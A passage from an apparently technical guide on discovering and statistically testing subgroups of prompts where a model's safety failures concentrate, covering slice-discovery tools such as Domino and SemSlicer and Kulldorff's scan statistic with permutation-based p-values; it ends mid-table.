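If a slice contains 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 rows has a 63% chance of including at least one row from it, whether the dataset has ten thousand rows or ten million. An evaluator can also sample only from the failures. If the same slice contains 5% of the failures, the chance rises to 99.4%. The search may still miss a pair of conditions that raise the failure rate only in combination, because each condition might fall outside the top 50 on its own.

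Sivaraman and colleagues demonstrated the tool on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 145,000 language-model responses to 38,000 prompts, with safety labels. Each row paired a prompt with two responses. The prompts had no attributes that the tool could search, so the researchers grouped related words from the prompts into 5,000 clusters and recorded which clusters appeared in each prompt. Searching 75,000 rows took about six seconds.

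Many of the worst slices concerned specific crimes, such as money laundering and cyberattacks. When a prompt contained words from both the "enforcement, personnel" cluster and the "law, laws" cluster, both responses were unsafe 84% of the time. The rate was 80% for the enforcement words alone and 52% for the law words alone, so most of the effect came from the enforcement words. A second search looked for prompts that drew one safe and one unsafe response. This happened with 29% of requests for addresses, compared with an average of 15.9%. Among address requests that also contained "try" or "trying", the rate was over 38%.

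These subgroups are leads for further testing. Sivaraman and colleagues give no significance tests or intervals for them, and each prompt appears in about two rows on average, so the rows are not independent. Divisi searches one part of the data and displays failure rates from another, but users can then re-rank the slices by the displayed rates, so the top slices again rank high partly by luck. Five of the 13 data scientists who tried the tool on airline survey data wondered whether its patterns might be random or spurious, and Divisi has no way to check this.

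### Clustering by meaning

Attributes made from words can miss a theme that people express in many different ways. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), developed for classifiers of images and medical signals, looks for themes in embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs get similar numbers.

In the first of its three steps, Domino computes an embedding for every example. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions that embeds both in the same space. For prompts, an ordinary text embedding would work, since the examples and their descriptions are both text.

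The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions by the classifier. The algorithm adjusts all of these together to maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

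where S_j is cluster j, and z_i, y_i and ŷ_i are the embedding, true label and prediction for example i. Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which labels and predictions differ most.

The weight γ sets the balance between making clusters coherent and concentrating errors in them. When γ is zero, clustering depends only on the embeddings, so clusters share a theme but may have ordinary error rates. As γ grows, cluster assignments depend more on the errors.

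A simplified version for a safety evaluation, in which a single failure label replaces the true label and the prediction, shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that clusters A and B are equally large, with failure rates of 5% and 10%, and that a prompt's embedding is twice as likely under A as under B. If the response failed, the odds that the prompt belongs to A rather than B are 2 to 1 at γ = 0, 1 to 1 at γ = 1, and 1 to 512 at γ = 10. If the response was acceptable, the odds at γ = 10 are about 3.4 to 1. Two prompts with the same meaning can therefore end up in different clusters only because one response failed.

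Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. They advise lowering it when the slices seem incoherent and raising it when the slices contain too few errors.

In the third step, Domino describes each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For one set of photographs, the phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. The description can only be as good as the list of phrases, so a safety evaluator would need phrases about users, requests and circumstances.

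### Newer ways to form a slice

Domino's mixture model treats each cluster as a roughly oval cloud of points. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, drop this assumption. They link each example to its nearest neighbors in embedding space and look for a set of examples with high losses and many links among them. Each example gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the algorithm maximizes

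$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n.$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, q_ij is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbors of example i and 0 otherwise, λ sets the importance of coherence, and α is the largest share of the data that the slice may take up. The examples with the highest weights form the slice.

The method needs only one loss per example, which could be a judge's failure label or numerical score, whereas Domino needs class labels and predictions. But Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution always uses the whole size allowance, α. An evaluator who sets α at 5% gets a slice with 5% of the data, however large the real problem is and even if there is none.

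In a test on online comments, a classifier recognized 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% in the slice that this method found. In Domino's slice it recognized 56.1%, only slightly below the overall rate. To interpret the new slice, Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare ten of its comments with ten toxic comments from the whole dataset. They concluded that the classifier tends to miss toxicity in comments that speak up for minorities. This weakness is plausible, but the description is based on only ten comments from the slice, and the researchers did not collect other comments of that kind to check it.

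*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) addresses the problem of interpretation by starting with a more transparent model, called a concept bottleneck model. This model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's size, and then uses only those predictions to choose its answer. CB-SLICE takes the examples the model got wrong and finds the concepts that most affect its answers. It then clusters these examples by the model's scores for those concepts and labels each cluster with the concepts that best define it.

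In one dataset, photographs of land birds usually have land in the background and those of waterbirds usually have water. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds in front of water, even though this is the obvious subgroup to suspect. One of CB-SLICE's clusters was narrower, containing land birds that the model had wrongly classified as medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in that dataset are waterbirds.

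CB-SLICE takes these explanations from the model's own reasoning steps, but it requires a concept bottleneck model and concept labels for the training data. A chatbot under evaluation is not a concept bottleneck model. CB-SLICE also clusters only the errors, so every slice has a failure rate of 100%. To get a meaningful rate, an evaluator must also find the examples that fit a slice's description but did not fail.

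In active slice discovery, people help define the slice as the search runs. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few examples already known to be inside or outside the slice, and trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations. The algorithm picks another example, a person says whether it belongs, and the classifier learns from the answer. Strategies that picked the examples the classifier was least certain about worked best.

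The experiments used comments from a toxicity dataset and activations from Llama 3.1. For several slices, labelling 2–10% of the examples gave nearly the same accuracy as labelling all of them. The best result was for comments with the reaction "disagree", where a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. A simpler classifier needed only a few hundred labels for comments about women or Christians, but made little progress on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000. Comments about the same identity group share vocabulary, which probably makes them easier to recognize.

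The experiment tested how efficiently a method can find the members of slices that people had already defined, so it did not test whether the method can discover new ones. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because if a slice contained 15% of the comments, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 85%.

### How often the proposals are right

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one known slice on which the classifier did badly. Most settings used photographs, and the rest used chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation the classifier relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found the true slice in 36% of the settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For natural images, the first phrase Domino returned was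 the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

Simple methods sometimes did as well or better. When the classifier relied on a misleading correlation, sorting examples by true label and prediction beat Domino's mixture model. An evaluator should therefore try plain tabulations before a clustering algorithm.

The benchmark is easier than a safety evaluation in two ways. It includes a trained classifier only if accuracy on the known slice is at least ten points lower than on the rest of the data, whereas a safety problem might raise the failure rate only from 2% to 6%. Every included classifier also has a weakness, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often a method proposes a slice when no weakness exists.

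Its main measure covers only the ten examples that best represent each proposed slice. On a later version with 886 settings, Yu and colleagues found that 36–53% of Domino's top ten belonged to the true slice, depending on the type of slice, compared with 47–61% for their own method. Konforti and colleagues also measured whole slices and found that the top ten can misrepresent the rest. In the bird photographs, for an ordinary neural network, 53% of the top ten in Domino's best-matching slices belonged to the known group, compared with only 5% of all the images in those slices.

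For a concept bottleneck model trained in one stage on the same photographs, CB-SLICE reached 83% for the top ten and 76% for whole slices, while Domino reached 62% and 24%. But the comparison favors CB-SLICE because CB-SLICE leaves out every example the model got right.

In practice, a person usually has to look at a slice and say what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people do this correctly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and took 20 slices each from Domino and PlaneSpot, another clustering method. As a baseline, they made 20 more sets by drawing images at random from the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these sets, one at a time, without knowing their source. For each set, they looked at up to 20 images and described a group on which they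 thought the model did badly. Three students saw each set, giving 180 hypotheses.

The researchers then searched for images that matched each description, checked the matches by hand and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that type of object. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44.

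| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Average number of images (out of 20) that fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Descriptions fit significantly more images for both algorithms than for the random errors, but only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses. The 35% for random errors shows that people can guess some of a model's weaknesses without any slice-discovery method. Because the study excluded descriptions with few matches, it provides little evidence about very specific weaknesses, which matter a great deal in safety work.

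The number of images in a slice that fit a description had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.06). Among hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. The three students all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. When people disagree about a slice, an evaluator can test all their descriptions, but each one adds a candidate to the multiple-testing correction.

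### Clusters that leave out the successes

Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherent slices mislead people because an algorithm that looks for errors is rewarded for selecting the failing members of a group and leaving out the others. The resulting slice has a clear theme and a high failure rate, but the theme also covers many examples outside the slice.

Suppose an evaluation contains 400 prompts about medication doses, and the model fails on 12 of them, or 3%, compared with a reference rate of 2%. A clustering algorithm groups 11 of the failures with 29 acceptable responses, so the cluster's failure rate is 27.5%. Someone reads these 40 prompts and correctly observes that they are all about medication doses. Testing only the 40 prompts in the cluster gives a p-value below one in a billion, while testing all 400 gives about 0.11.

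A Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this problem, since the cluster's p-value would remain significant even after correcting for a million tests. The p-value calculation assumes that cluster membership doesn't depend on the outcome, but here the algorithm used the outcome to assign membership. Collecting more data and clustering it in the same way would produce a larger cluster with the same flaw.

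The high rate could also reflect a narrower weakness. Perhaps most of the 11 failures concern doses for children, and the reader chose too broad a description. To check, the reader can write down "doses for children", find every prompt that fits, and count both failures and successes.

### Collecting every member with a language model

Keyword searches can collect some of these prompts, but they miss many. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that a search of hotel reviews for the word "location" matched only 5.9% of the reviews about location. A longer pattern, with words such as "walk" and "neighborhood", matched 65%, but they had to read 30% of the relevant reviews to write it.

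SemSlicer has a language model read every example and answer a question such as "Is the text related to immigrants?" A stronger model can help write the question and supply eight worked examples, and a person can edit the wording. A cheaper model then labels the whole dataset. An evaluator should show this model the prompt and any information about the user, but not the response or whether it was labelled a failure. Otherwise the outcome could again affect which examples are put in the subgroup.

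Yang and colleagues tested nine versions of SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of collected examples that belong to the slice with the share of the slice's members that the tool collects. The average F1 score ranged from 58.2% to 75.9% across versions, and the best version used both worked examples and a question that a person had edited. Labeling 6,000 examples for one slice cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers. The labeling model was small even for 2024, so current models would probably do better.

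Rare slices were harder. In a set of news-site comments where each slice made up between 0.5% and 2.9% of the data, the best version averaged only 59.2%. When a slice is rare, even a fairly accurate labeler can collect mostly prompts from outside it. If a slice makes up 1% of the prompts, and the labeler recognizes 90% of its members but wrongly includes 2% of all other prompts, only about 31% of the prompts it collects will belong to the slice. If the true failure rate is 20% in the slice and 1% elsewhere, the failure rate among the collected prompts will be about 7%.

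Mistakes like these usually hide part of a failure, but they can also cause a false alarm. Of the 26 slices, SemSlicer's versions flagged all seven on which a classifier did significantly worse, plus one on which it did not. That one consisted of comments about gay people in a test of hate-speech detection. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true slice, slightly above its average, but 63.8% on SemSlicer's version. This may be because SemSlicer included comments about transgender people, on which accuracy was only 53.3%. For a small slice, people can read everything the model collected and remove the mistakes, as long as they don't see which responses failed. They should also read a sample of what it left out.

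### Choosing candidates by relevance

An evaluator with a tool that can collect the members of any slice can start by writing the candidate slices. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write them. Its system, SMART, takes a description of the data and the task and proposes groups on which a model is likely to fail, with a reason for each. It then turns the proposals into rules and tests them on data. For a model that predicted outcomes for cancer patients, SMART proposed that accuracy would be lower for patients aged 72 or over, and the gap was 19.4 percentage points. It also proposed patients with two or more other illnesses, but that gap was only 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.9.

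The statistical benefit comes from having fewer candidates. Detecting a failure rate of 6% against a reference rate of 2% with 80% power takes about 347 responses per slice when the evaluator corrects for 1,000 candidates, and about 197 when there are ten. These figures use the normal approximation. The exact sizes are somewhat larger, but the difference between them is similar.

Rauba and colleagues compared the approach with searches that use only the data. For a logistic regression model on the cancer dataset, the top slice from SMART had an accuracy gap of 37 points on new data, compared with 26 for SliceLine and 1 for Slice Finder. They also simulated failures by damaging a model's predictions for some of five subgroups. With one damaged subgroup, SMART never missed it and SliceLine missed it 25% of the time. With three, SMART missed 38% and SliceLine missed 70%.

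All these tests used tables with meaningful column names, such as age and income. When one experiment added columns of random numbers, SMART ignored them, while the other methods often built slices from them. In real prompts, it is less obvious what is irrelevant. A language model asked where a chatbot might fail would probably suggest teenagers in distress, but is unlikely to suggest people bored on a fishing trip. Relevance is a good way to choose candidates for a formal test, and an open-ended search of separate data can look for unexpected subgroups.

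Before SMART proposes subgroups, Rauba and colleagues give its language model information about failures in the training data. A model that has seen where the failures are may have implicitly searched through thousands of subgroups to propose ten. Correcting for ten tests is enough only if the tests use data that had no part in choosing the proposals.

### Turning a proposal into a membership rule

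What the testing stage needs is a written rule that decides, for any new prompt, whether it belongs to the slice. Most discovery methods return something else:

| Method | Input besides the examples | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder, SliceLine, Divisi | Attributes and a failure label or error score | A combination of attribute values |
| Domino | Embeddings, true labels, predictions and a list of phrases | A cluster with a short description |
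| Manifold compactness | Embeddings, a loss for each example and a maximum slice size | A set of examples |
| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model and concept labels | A cluster of errors with the names of concepts |
| Active slice discovery | Embeddings or activations and a person's answers | A classifier for membership |
| Context-aware testing | A description of the data and the task | A written hypothesis and a rule |

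A combination of attribute values can serve as a rule if the attributes are available for new prompts. A trained classifier can too, although nobody may be able to describe what it selects. For a cluster, someone has to write the rule. "The user states an age under 18 or says that they attend secondary school" is much clearer than "vulnerable young users", which is too vague for two people to apply in the same way. The rule should also specify whether a statement earlier in the conversation counts, and what to do when the user is asking on behalf of someone else. Johnson and colleagues wrote a labeling guide so that they would decide consistently which images matched a description.

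If a language model applies the rule, the evaluator should also record the model's version and the exact question it was given, because changing either can change which cases belong to the subgroup. The testing stage also needs the total number of candidates, including alternative descriptions of the same cluster and rules that no longer looked promising after all their members were counted.

It helps to have two people apply the rule to a few dozen prompts from the discovery set without seeing the responses. If they often disagree, the evaluator can still reword the rule and collect the members again. Once anyone has seen the holdout labels, any change to the wording creates a new candidate that needs fresh prompts for a proper test.

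## Testing the worst subgroup with Kulldorff's scan statistic

Epidemiologists had to solve this problem long before AI evaluators did. Cases of a rare disease are never spread evenly, so some town always has the highest leukemia rate, and its residents want to know whether something local caused it. *Applications of Spatial Scan Statistics* (Costa and Kulldorff, 2009) describes a case from Sweden in which the press reported a cluster of childhood leukemia. A later analysis found no significant clusters, and the reported one was not among the top three. By contrast, an analysis of 84 cases of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, found a significant cluster of five, and investigators identified a local butcher's shop as the likely source.

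Kulldorff and Nagarwalla introduced the method behind these analyses in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995), and Kulldorff set out its general theory in 1997. The method moves a circular window of varying size over the map, scores each window by comparing the disease rate inside it with the rate outside, and tests whether the highest score, called the scan statistic, is higher than chance would produce. The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry still teaches the method in its *SatScan Tutorials* (2025), which explain how to look for unusual patterns in cancer data with SaTScan, the free software that implements it.

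In a safety evaluation, failures replace cases, responses replace the population, and candidate slices replace windows. The score uses only counts, so it works for slices of prompts with a shared property as well as for windows of neighboring places. *A comparison of spatial scan methods for cluster detection*, by French, Meysami and colleagues, notes that the many versions of the method differ mainly in which windows they consider.

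### Scoring one slice

Suppose an evaluation has N responses with C failures, and a slice has n responses with c failures. If every response fails with the same probability p, the probability of the observed labels is p^C (1 − p)^(N−C). This is highest when p equals the overall failure rate, C/N. The alternative is that responses in the slice fail with one probability and all others with a lower one. The labels are then most probable when these two probabilities equal the observed rates inside and outside the slice,

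$$p_{\text{in}}=\frac{c}{n},\qquad p_{\text{out}}=\frac{C-c}{N-n}.$$

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two maximum probabilities. With p now standing for C/N, it is

$$\Lambda = c\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p}+(n-c)\log\frac{1-p_{\text{in}}}{1-p}+(C-c)\log\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{p}+(N-n-C+c)\log\frac{1-p_{\text{out}}}{1-p}.$$

If the rate inside the slice is no higher than the rate outside, the score is zero.

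For example, a set of 10,000 responses might contain 200 failures, with 20 of them in a slice of 300 responses. The failure rate is then 2% overall, 6.67% in the slice and 1.86% outside it. The four terms of the log-likelihood ratio are 24.1, −13.7, −13.5 and 14.0, which add up to 10.9. The observed labels are therefore about 57,000 times as probable with separate rates inside and outside the slice as with a single rate, when the rates in both cases are chosen to make the labels as probable as possible.

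The score depends on both the failure rate and the amount of data. In the same evaluation, a slice of 20 responses with four failures has a failure rate three times as high but a score of only 6.0.

### Reshuffling the failures

A slice chosen in advance would very rarely score 10.9 by chance. If 200 failures fell at random among the 10,000 responses, 20 or more would land in that slice about twice in a million tries. But the search picked this slice because it had the highest score, so the right comparison is with the highest scores that chance produces.

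No general formula gives the distribution of these maximum scores, so the evaluator simulates it. The prompts keep their slice memberships, while the 200 failure labels are reassigned at random among the 10,000 responses. The evaluator then recomputes the score of every candidate slice and records only the highest. After 999 such shuffles, the evaluator counts how many of the recorded maximums are at least 10.9. If there are 12, the p-value is

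$$\frac{12+1}{999+1}=0.013.$$

Adding the ones counts the real data as one of the 1,000 datasets. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* (Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff, 2010) explains why this works. If the null hypothesis holds, chance generated the real data in the same way as the shuffled data, so the real maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has exactly a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50, apart from ties. The argument also holds for 19 shuffles, but more shuffles give the test more power.

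With 999 shuffles, the p-value can never be below 0.001, and it varies slightly between sets of shuffles. Another 999 might well give 0.009 or 0.017 instead of 0.013. Either would be valid, provided the evaluator doesn't run both sets and report the smaller p-value. To estimate very small p-values, Abrams and colleagues fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for maximum values, to the simulated scores and calculate the p-value from its tail.

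Comparing maximums corrects for the whole search because every candidate can produce the highest score in every shuffle. Searching more slices produces higher maximums by chance, so the observed maximum must be higher to be significant. The shuffles also account for overlap. If two slices share 290 of their 300 responses, their scores rise and fall together, and the second adds almost nothing to the maximum. A Bonferroni correction would count both in full. In this example, a p-value of 0.013 is roughly what Bonferroni would give for 5,700 candidates. If the search had covered 50,000 heavily overlapping slices, Bonferroni would have given about 0.11.

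The test is also valid for algorithms that use the failures to choose which slices to consider, as long as the algorithm runs again from the start on every shuffled dataset. A clustering method that groups failures together will do the same with shuffled failures, and the high scores of those groups raise the threshold that a real group must exceed. Sivaraman and colleagues' search of 75,000 rows took six seconds, so 999 repeats would take about an hour and 40 minutes. But a person can't feasibly study 999 shuffled datasets and describe the worst cluster in each, so a slice that a person described after seeing the failures needs to be tested on fresh data.

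The test is somewhat stricter on small slices than on large ones. *Data-driven inference for the spatial scan statistic* (Almeida, Duarte and colleagues, 2011) ran a million simulations on each of two maps, one of the area around Belo Horizonte in Brazil and one of the northeastern United States. In most simulations the highest-scoring cluster was very small, so small clusters largely determined the cutoff score for clusters of every size. When the top cluster was small, it passed the 5% cutoff only about 3% to 4% of the time, and when it was large, it passed more than 5% of the time. The paper suggests comparing the highest score in the real data only with simulated maximums from clusters of the same size. This matters mainly when the p-value is close to the cutoff.

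### What a significant maximum leaves open

The shuffles test the global null hypothesis that failures are unrelated to any of the candidate slices. If this hypothesis is true, the probability of reporting any slice is at most 5%, so the test controls the familywise error rate in that case. If the test rejects the hypothesis, failures are probably concentrated somewhere near the top slice, but the exact location is much less certain.

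Suppose the slice with a score of 10.9 is "Swahili and medicine", and "Swahili and medicine, with a question about doses" scores 10.5. The p-value of 0.013 is no reason to prefer the first description. Abdurrob and Kulldorff (2016), in *SaTScan Tutorial #3*, show the same uncertainty on a map of breast cancer in New York State. The scan found one large cluster, covering much of Long Island and the southeastern Hudson Valley, when clusters could contain up to 25% of the expected cases. It found two separate clusters when the limit was 10%. They write that the correct set is "both sets and neither", because a reported cluster probably includes some places with no excess risk and leaves out some that have it.

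Evaluators will also want to test the slices with the second- and third-highest scores. The standard approach compares each score with the same maximums from the shuffled data. In *Using Gini coefficient to determining optimal cluster reporting sizes*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2016) describe this as testing whether a secondary cluster can reject the null hypothesis on its own strength. They also warn that a scan can find thousands of significant overlapping clusters, many almost identical. To avoid this repetition, SaTScan traditionally reports the top cluster, then the highest-scoring one that doesn't overlap it, and so on.

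For slices that don't overlap, the standard approach is usually too cautious. It compares the second-best score with the highest score from each shuffled dataset, and the failures in the top slice raise the failure rate outside every other slice. *Spatial Scan Statistics Adjusted for Multiple Clusters* (Zhang, Assunção and Kulldorff, 2010) proposes a sequential test. If the top slice is significant, the analyst deletes all its data, scans what remains with new simulations, and repeats this until no slice is significant.

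They tested the idea on simulated maps of 245 counties. When only one real cluster existed, the second scan falsely reported a second one 4% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When there were two, it found the second more often than the standard scan did. Power improved most for a pair of clusters with 16 counties each, rising from 44% to 84%. On real data about breast cancer deaths in the same region, the standard scan found only one significant cluster, around New York City and Philadelphia, while the sequential test found six. Boston had 5,966 deaths, compared with 5,726 expected under the standard scan, which gave a p-value of 0.40. Excluding the New York cluster lowered the expected number to 5,565 and the p-value to 0.0001.

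Rescanning also lowers the score of a slice that looks bad only because it overlaps the one just removed. Suppose the evaluation has 500 responses to Swahili prompts, with 24 failures. The 300 responses in "Swahili and medicine" account for 20 of those failures, and the other 200 fail at the ordinary rate of 2%. The slice "Swahili" scores 7.8 in the first scan, but almost zero after the medical responses are removed. An unrelated slice with 20 failures in 400 responses rises from 6.9 to 7.9. The evaluator should therefore investigate the unrelated slice next, using new shuffles of the remaining 9,700 responses to test whether 7.9 is unusually high.

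The first scan may also report only part of a real problem. For example, the model may fail on all medical prompts in East African languages, but the first scan reports only the Swahili ones. Once those are deleted, the second scan could report the rest as a separate finding. Someone needs to read the two descriptions together before counting them as two weaknesses.

### Shuffles that break up prompt families

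Reassigning the labels one response at a time assumes that responses fail independently. Chickenpox cases aren't independent, because one case leads to others nearby. Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, applied the standard scan to chickenpox data from 22 French regions over 117 four-week periods and found a significant cluster in 109 of the periods. When they simulated from a model that included the correlation between regions, only two periods had significant clusters. They also tested artificial data that had no clusters, only random variation that nearby counties partly shared. On these data, a scan that was supposed to raise a false alarm 1% of the time did so up to 80% of the time.

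Repeated samples and paraphrases have the same effect in an evaluation. Suppose the 10,000 responses are five answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and each prompt fails either all five times or never. The 200 failures then come from 40 prompts, and the slice contains four of these among its 60 prompts. If the evaluator shuffles whole prompts, four or more failing prompts will land in that slice about 3% of the time. Shuffling individual responses would put 20 or more failures there only about twice in a million. At 3%, a search of even a few dozen slices would produce such a result by chance.

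To fix this, the evaluator can shuffle whole prompt families as blocks, swapping blocks only with others of about the same size. This works when each family lies entirely inside or outside each slice. If the slices split families, as when every task appears under many descriptions of the user, the evaluator should shuffle labels only among the versions of one task. For data like CrowdStrike's, this would mean shuffling the configurations within each task and keeping the five answers from each configuration together.

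### Differences in difficulty

A scan can also report a cluster whose cause is already known. Costa and Kulldorff point out that a cancer study must always adjust for age, because otherwise it will find clusters wherever many old people live. Likewise, a slice of a safety evaluation that contains unusually many jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, will have a high failure rate whatever its topic or language.

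Epidemiologists deal with this by calculating how many cases each place would have if people of each age had the average risk for their age. For an evaluation, the expected number of failures in a slice is

$$b=\sum_k n_k\,\frac{C_k}{N_k},$$

where n_k is the number of responses in the slice at difficulty level k, and C_k and N_k are the failures and responses at that level in the whole evaluation. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks and fail 11% of the time, while the rest fail 1% of the time. If the slice of 300 contains 110 jailbreaks, its expected number of failures is 110 × 0.11 + 190 × 0.01, or 14, rather than 6.

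The shuffles should stay within the same levels, so that failures on jailbreaks move only to other jailbreaks. In this example, about 6% of such shuffles would put 20 or more failures in the slice, even before accounting for the search. The score should also use the expected count. Otherwise, slices full of jailbreaks will have the highest scores in every shuffle and hide weaknesses elsewhere.

But adjustment can hide a real failure. An evaluator who adjusts for language can no longer find that the model fails more often in Swahili. The levels should describe things that make any request harder, such as the type of attack, and the evaluator should choose them before seeing which slices fail.

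### Limits chosen after the fact

Every scan limits the size of its windows. SaTScan never allows a cluster to contain more than half the population, because a high rate in 90% of a region is better described as a low rate in the remaining 10%. Trying several limits and keeping the most interesting result is a mistake, because the shuffles correct only for the slices in their own run. Han and colleagues reviewed 81 papers from 2015 that used SaTScan in cancer research and found this mistake in eight. Anyone who has tried several limits should report the p-value from the run with the largest one, since that run also covers all the smaller windows.

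A high upper limit on subgroup size can have little effect on the p-value. In Abdurrob and Kulldorff's analysis, one cluster had a p-value of 0.188 with a limit of 25% and 0.185 with a limit of 10%. The minimum size probably matters more in an evaluation, because tiny subgroups produce so many of the highest scores that arise by chance. If someone gets a p-value of 0.08 with a minimum of 20 responses, then raises the minimum to 100 and gets 0.03, they have to report 0.08.

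Running separate scans for different outcomes also raises the chance of a false alarm. Abdurrob and Kulldorff warn that scanning once for high rates and once for low rates, each at the 5% level, gives nearly a 10% chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who scans for harmful answers and then for needless refusals has the same problem, and can correct for it by halving the significance cutoff for each scan to 2.5%.

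### Comparing with expected counts

Kulldorff's score compares each slice with the rest of the same evaluation, so it cannot detect a failure that affects every slice equally. An expected-count scan, which statisticians call expectation-based, compares each slice with a baseline instead. If the baseline predicts b failures and the slice has c, which is more than b, the score is

$$c\log\frac{c}{b}+b-c.$$

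This formula assumes that the count follows a Poisson distribution, a reasonable approximation when failures are rare and independent. With 20 failures and 6 expected, the score is 10.1, close to the 10.9 from Kulldorff's formula. With 14 expected, after adjusting for jailbreaks, the score is only 1.1. The baseline can come from earlier versions of the model, a statistical model of prompt difficulty, or a fixed tolerance, such as 2% of the slice's responses.

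*An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* (Neill, 2009) tested both kinds of score on four sets of daily health data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania: emergency visits for breathing problems, and sales of cough and cold medicine, fever medicine and thermometers. Neill added 12,000 simulated outbreaks to the real counts and set every method to allow one false alarm a month. Kulldorff's score detected between 11% and 61% of the outbreaks that affected the whole county, depending on the dataset and how the baseline was calculated, while the expected-count Poisson score detected at least 82%. Kulldorff's score detected small outbreaks sooner than the Poisson score on the two datasets with high daily counts and later on the other two.

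The study also tested setting the cutoff by random simulation. On days without added outbreaks, about 5% should have been significant at the 0.05 level. For the emergency visits, the share was 5% to 7% with the two Poisson methods. For the three sets of sales data, it ranged from 11% to 57%, because real sales vary more than the simulations assumed and move together across the county.

Neill instead calculated the maximum score for every day in the historical record and used a high percentile of those scores as the cutoff. This often detected outbreaks sooner at the same false alarm rate. With the simplest baseline, the expected-count Poisson score took an average of 4.2 days to detect a medium-sized outbreak in the cough and cold data, compared with 6.4 days when the p-value came from 100 random simulations. The simulations gave so many ordinary days the lowest possible p-value that a real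 outbreak could not be distinguished from them. Using 1,000 simulations helped little, but the Gumbel approximation removed most of the difference. Neill recommends calibrating on at least a year of history where possible, which also avoids the need to run simulations.

This evidence comes from simulated outbreaks in one county, and three of the four datasets cover the same period. The case for setting the cutoff from past data is still strong, because those data contain the real process's correlations, including ones that nobody thought to model. A developer who runs the same safety tests on every new build of a model could do the same by recording the highest slice score from each build and investigating when a new build's score exceeds nearly all the earlier ones. The prompts, the judge and the list of candidate slices would have to stay the same, and estimating a 5% cutoff with any precision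 would take a hundred or more past runs.

A baseline drawn from past results can also hide a long-standing weakness. If every earlier build failed teenagers 20% of the time, the baseline will predict that rate, and a scan for unexpected increases won't flag it. Neill used a baseline of recent counts, which is appropriate for finding new outbreaks. An evaluator who is testing a model for the first time, or looking for weaknesses it has always had, needs to compare subgroups within the dataset.

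## Scanning attribute combinations and hazard taxonomies

A disease scan can form candidate clusters by drawing circles on a map, because places that share a cause of illness tend to be near one another. Prompts have no physical location, so an evaluator can instead form candidate groups from a table of attributes, whose values combine into slices, or from a tree of categories, in which a broad hazard such as fraud divides into narrower ones such as phishing.

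The combinations multiply quickly. Suppose every prompt has five attributes, such as language and topic, with six values each. If a slice can fix one value of an attribute or ignore the attribute, there are 7⁵, or 16,807, slices. But a weakness could cover Swahili, Hausa and Amharic while leaving out English. If a slice can include any non-empty subset of an attribute's values, each attribute offers 2⁶ − 1 = 63 choices, and the five together offer

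$$63^5 = 992{,}436{,}543$$

slices. A sixth attribute would raise the number to more than 62 billion. The Monte Carlo test would also have to repeat the whole search on each of 999 simulated datasets.

### Sorting the values of one attribute

Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, proved that many scan scores have a property called linear-time subset scanning, which lets an evaluator find the highest-scoring subset of a single attribute's values without scoring every subset. The evaluator gives each value a priority, which for the expected-count score is its observed failures divided by its expected failures, and sorts the values from highest to lowest priority. The best subset is always the first k values in that order, for some k, so an attribute with n values needs n scores instead of 2ⁿ.

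Here is an example with four languages and a reference rate of 2%:

| Language | Responses | Expected failures | Observed failures | Priority | Score of this language and all those above it |
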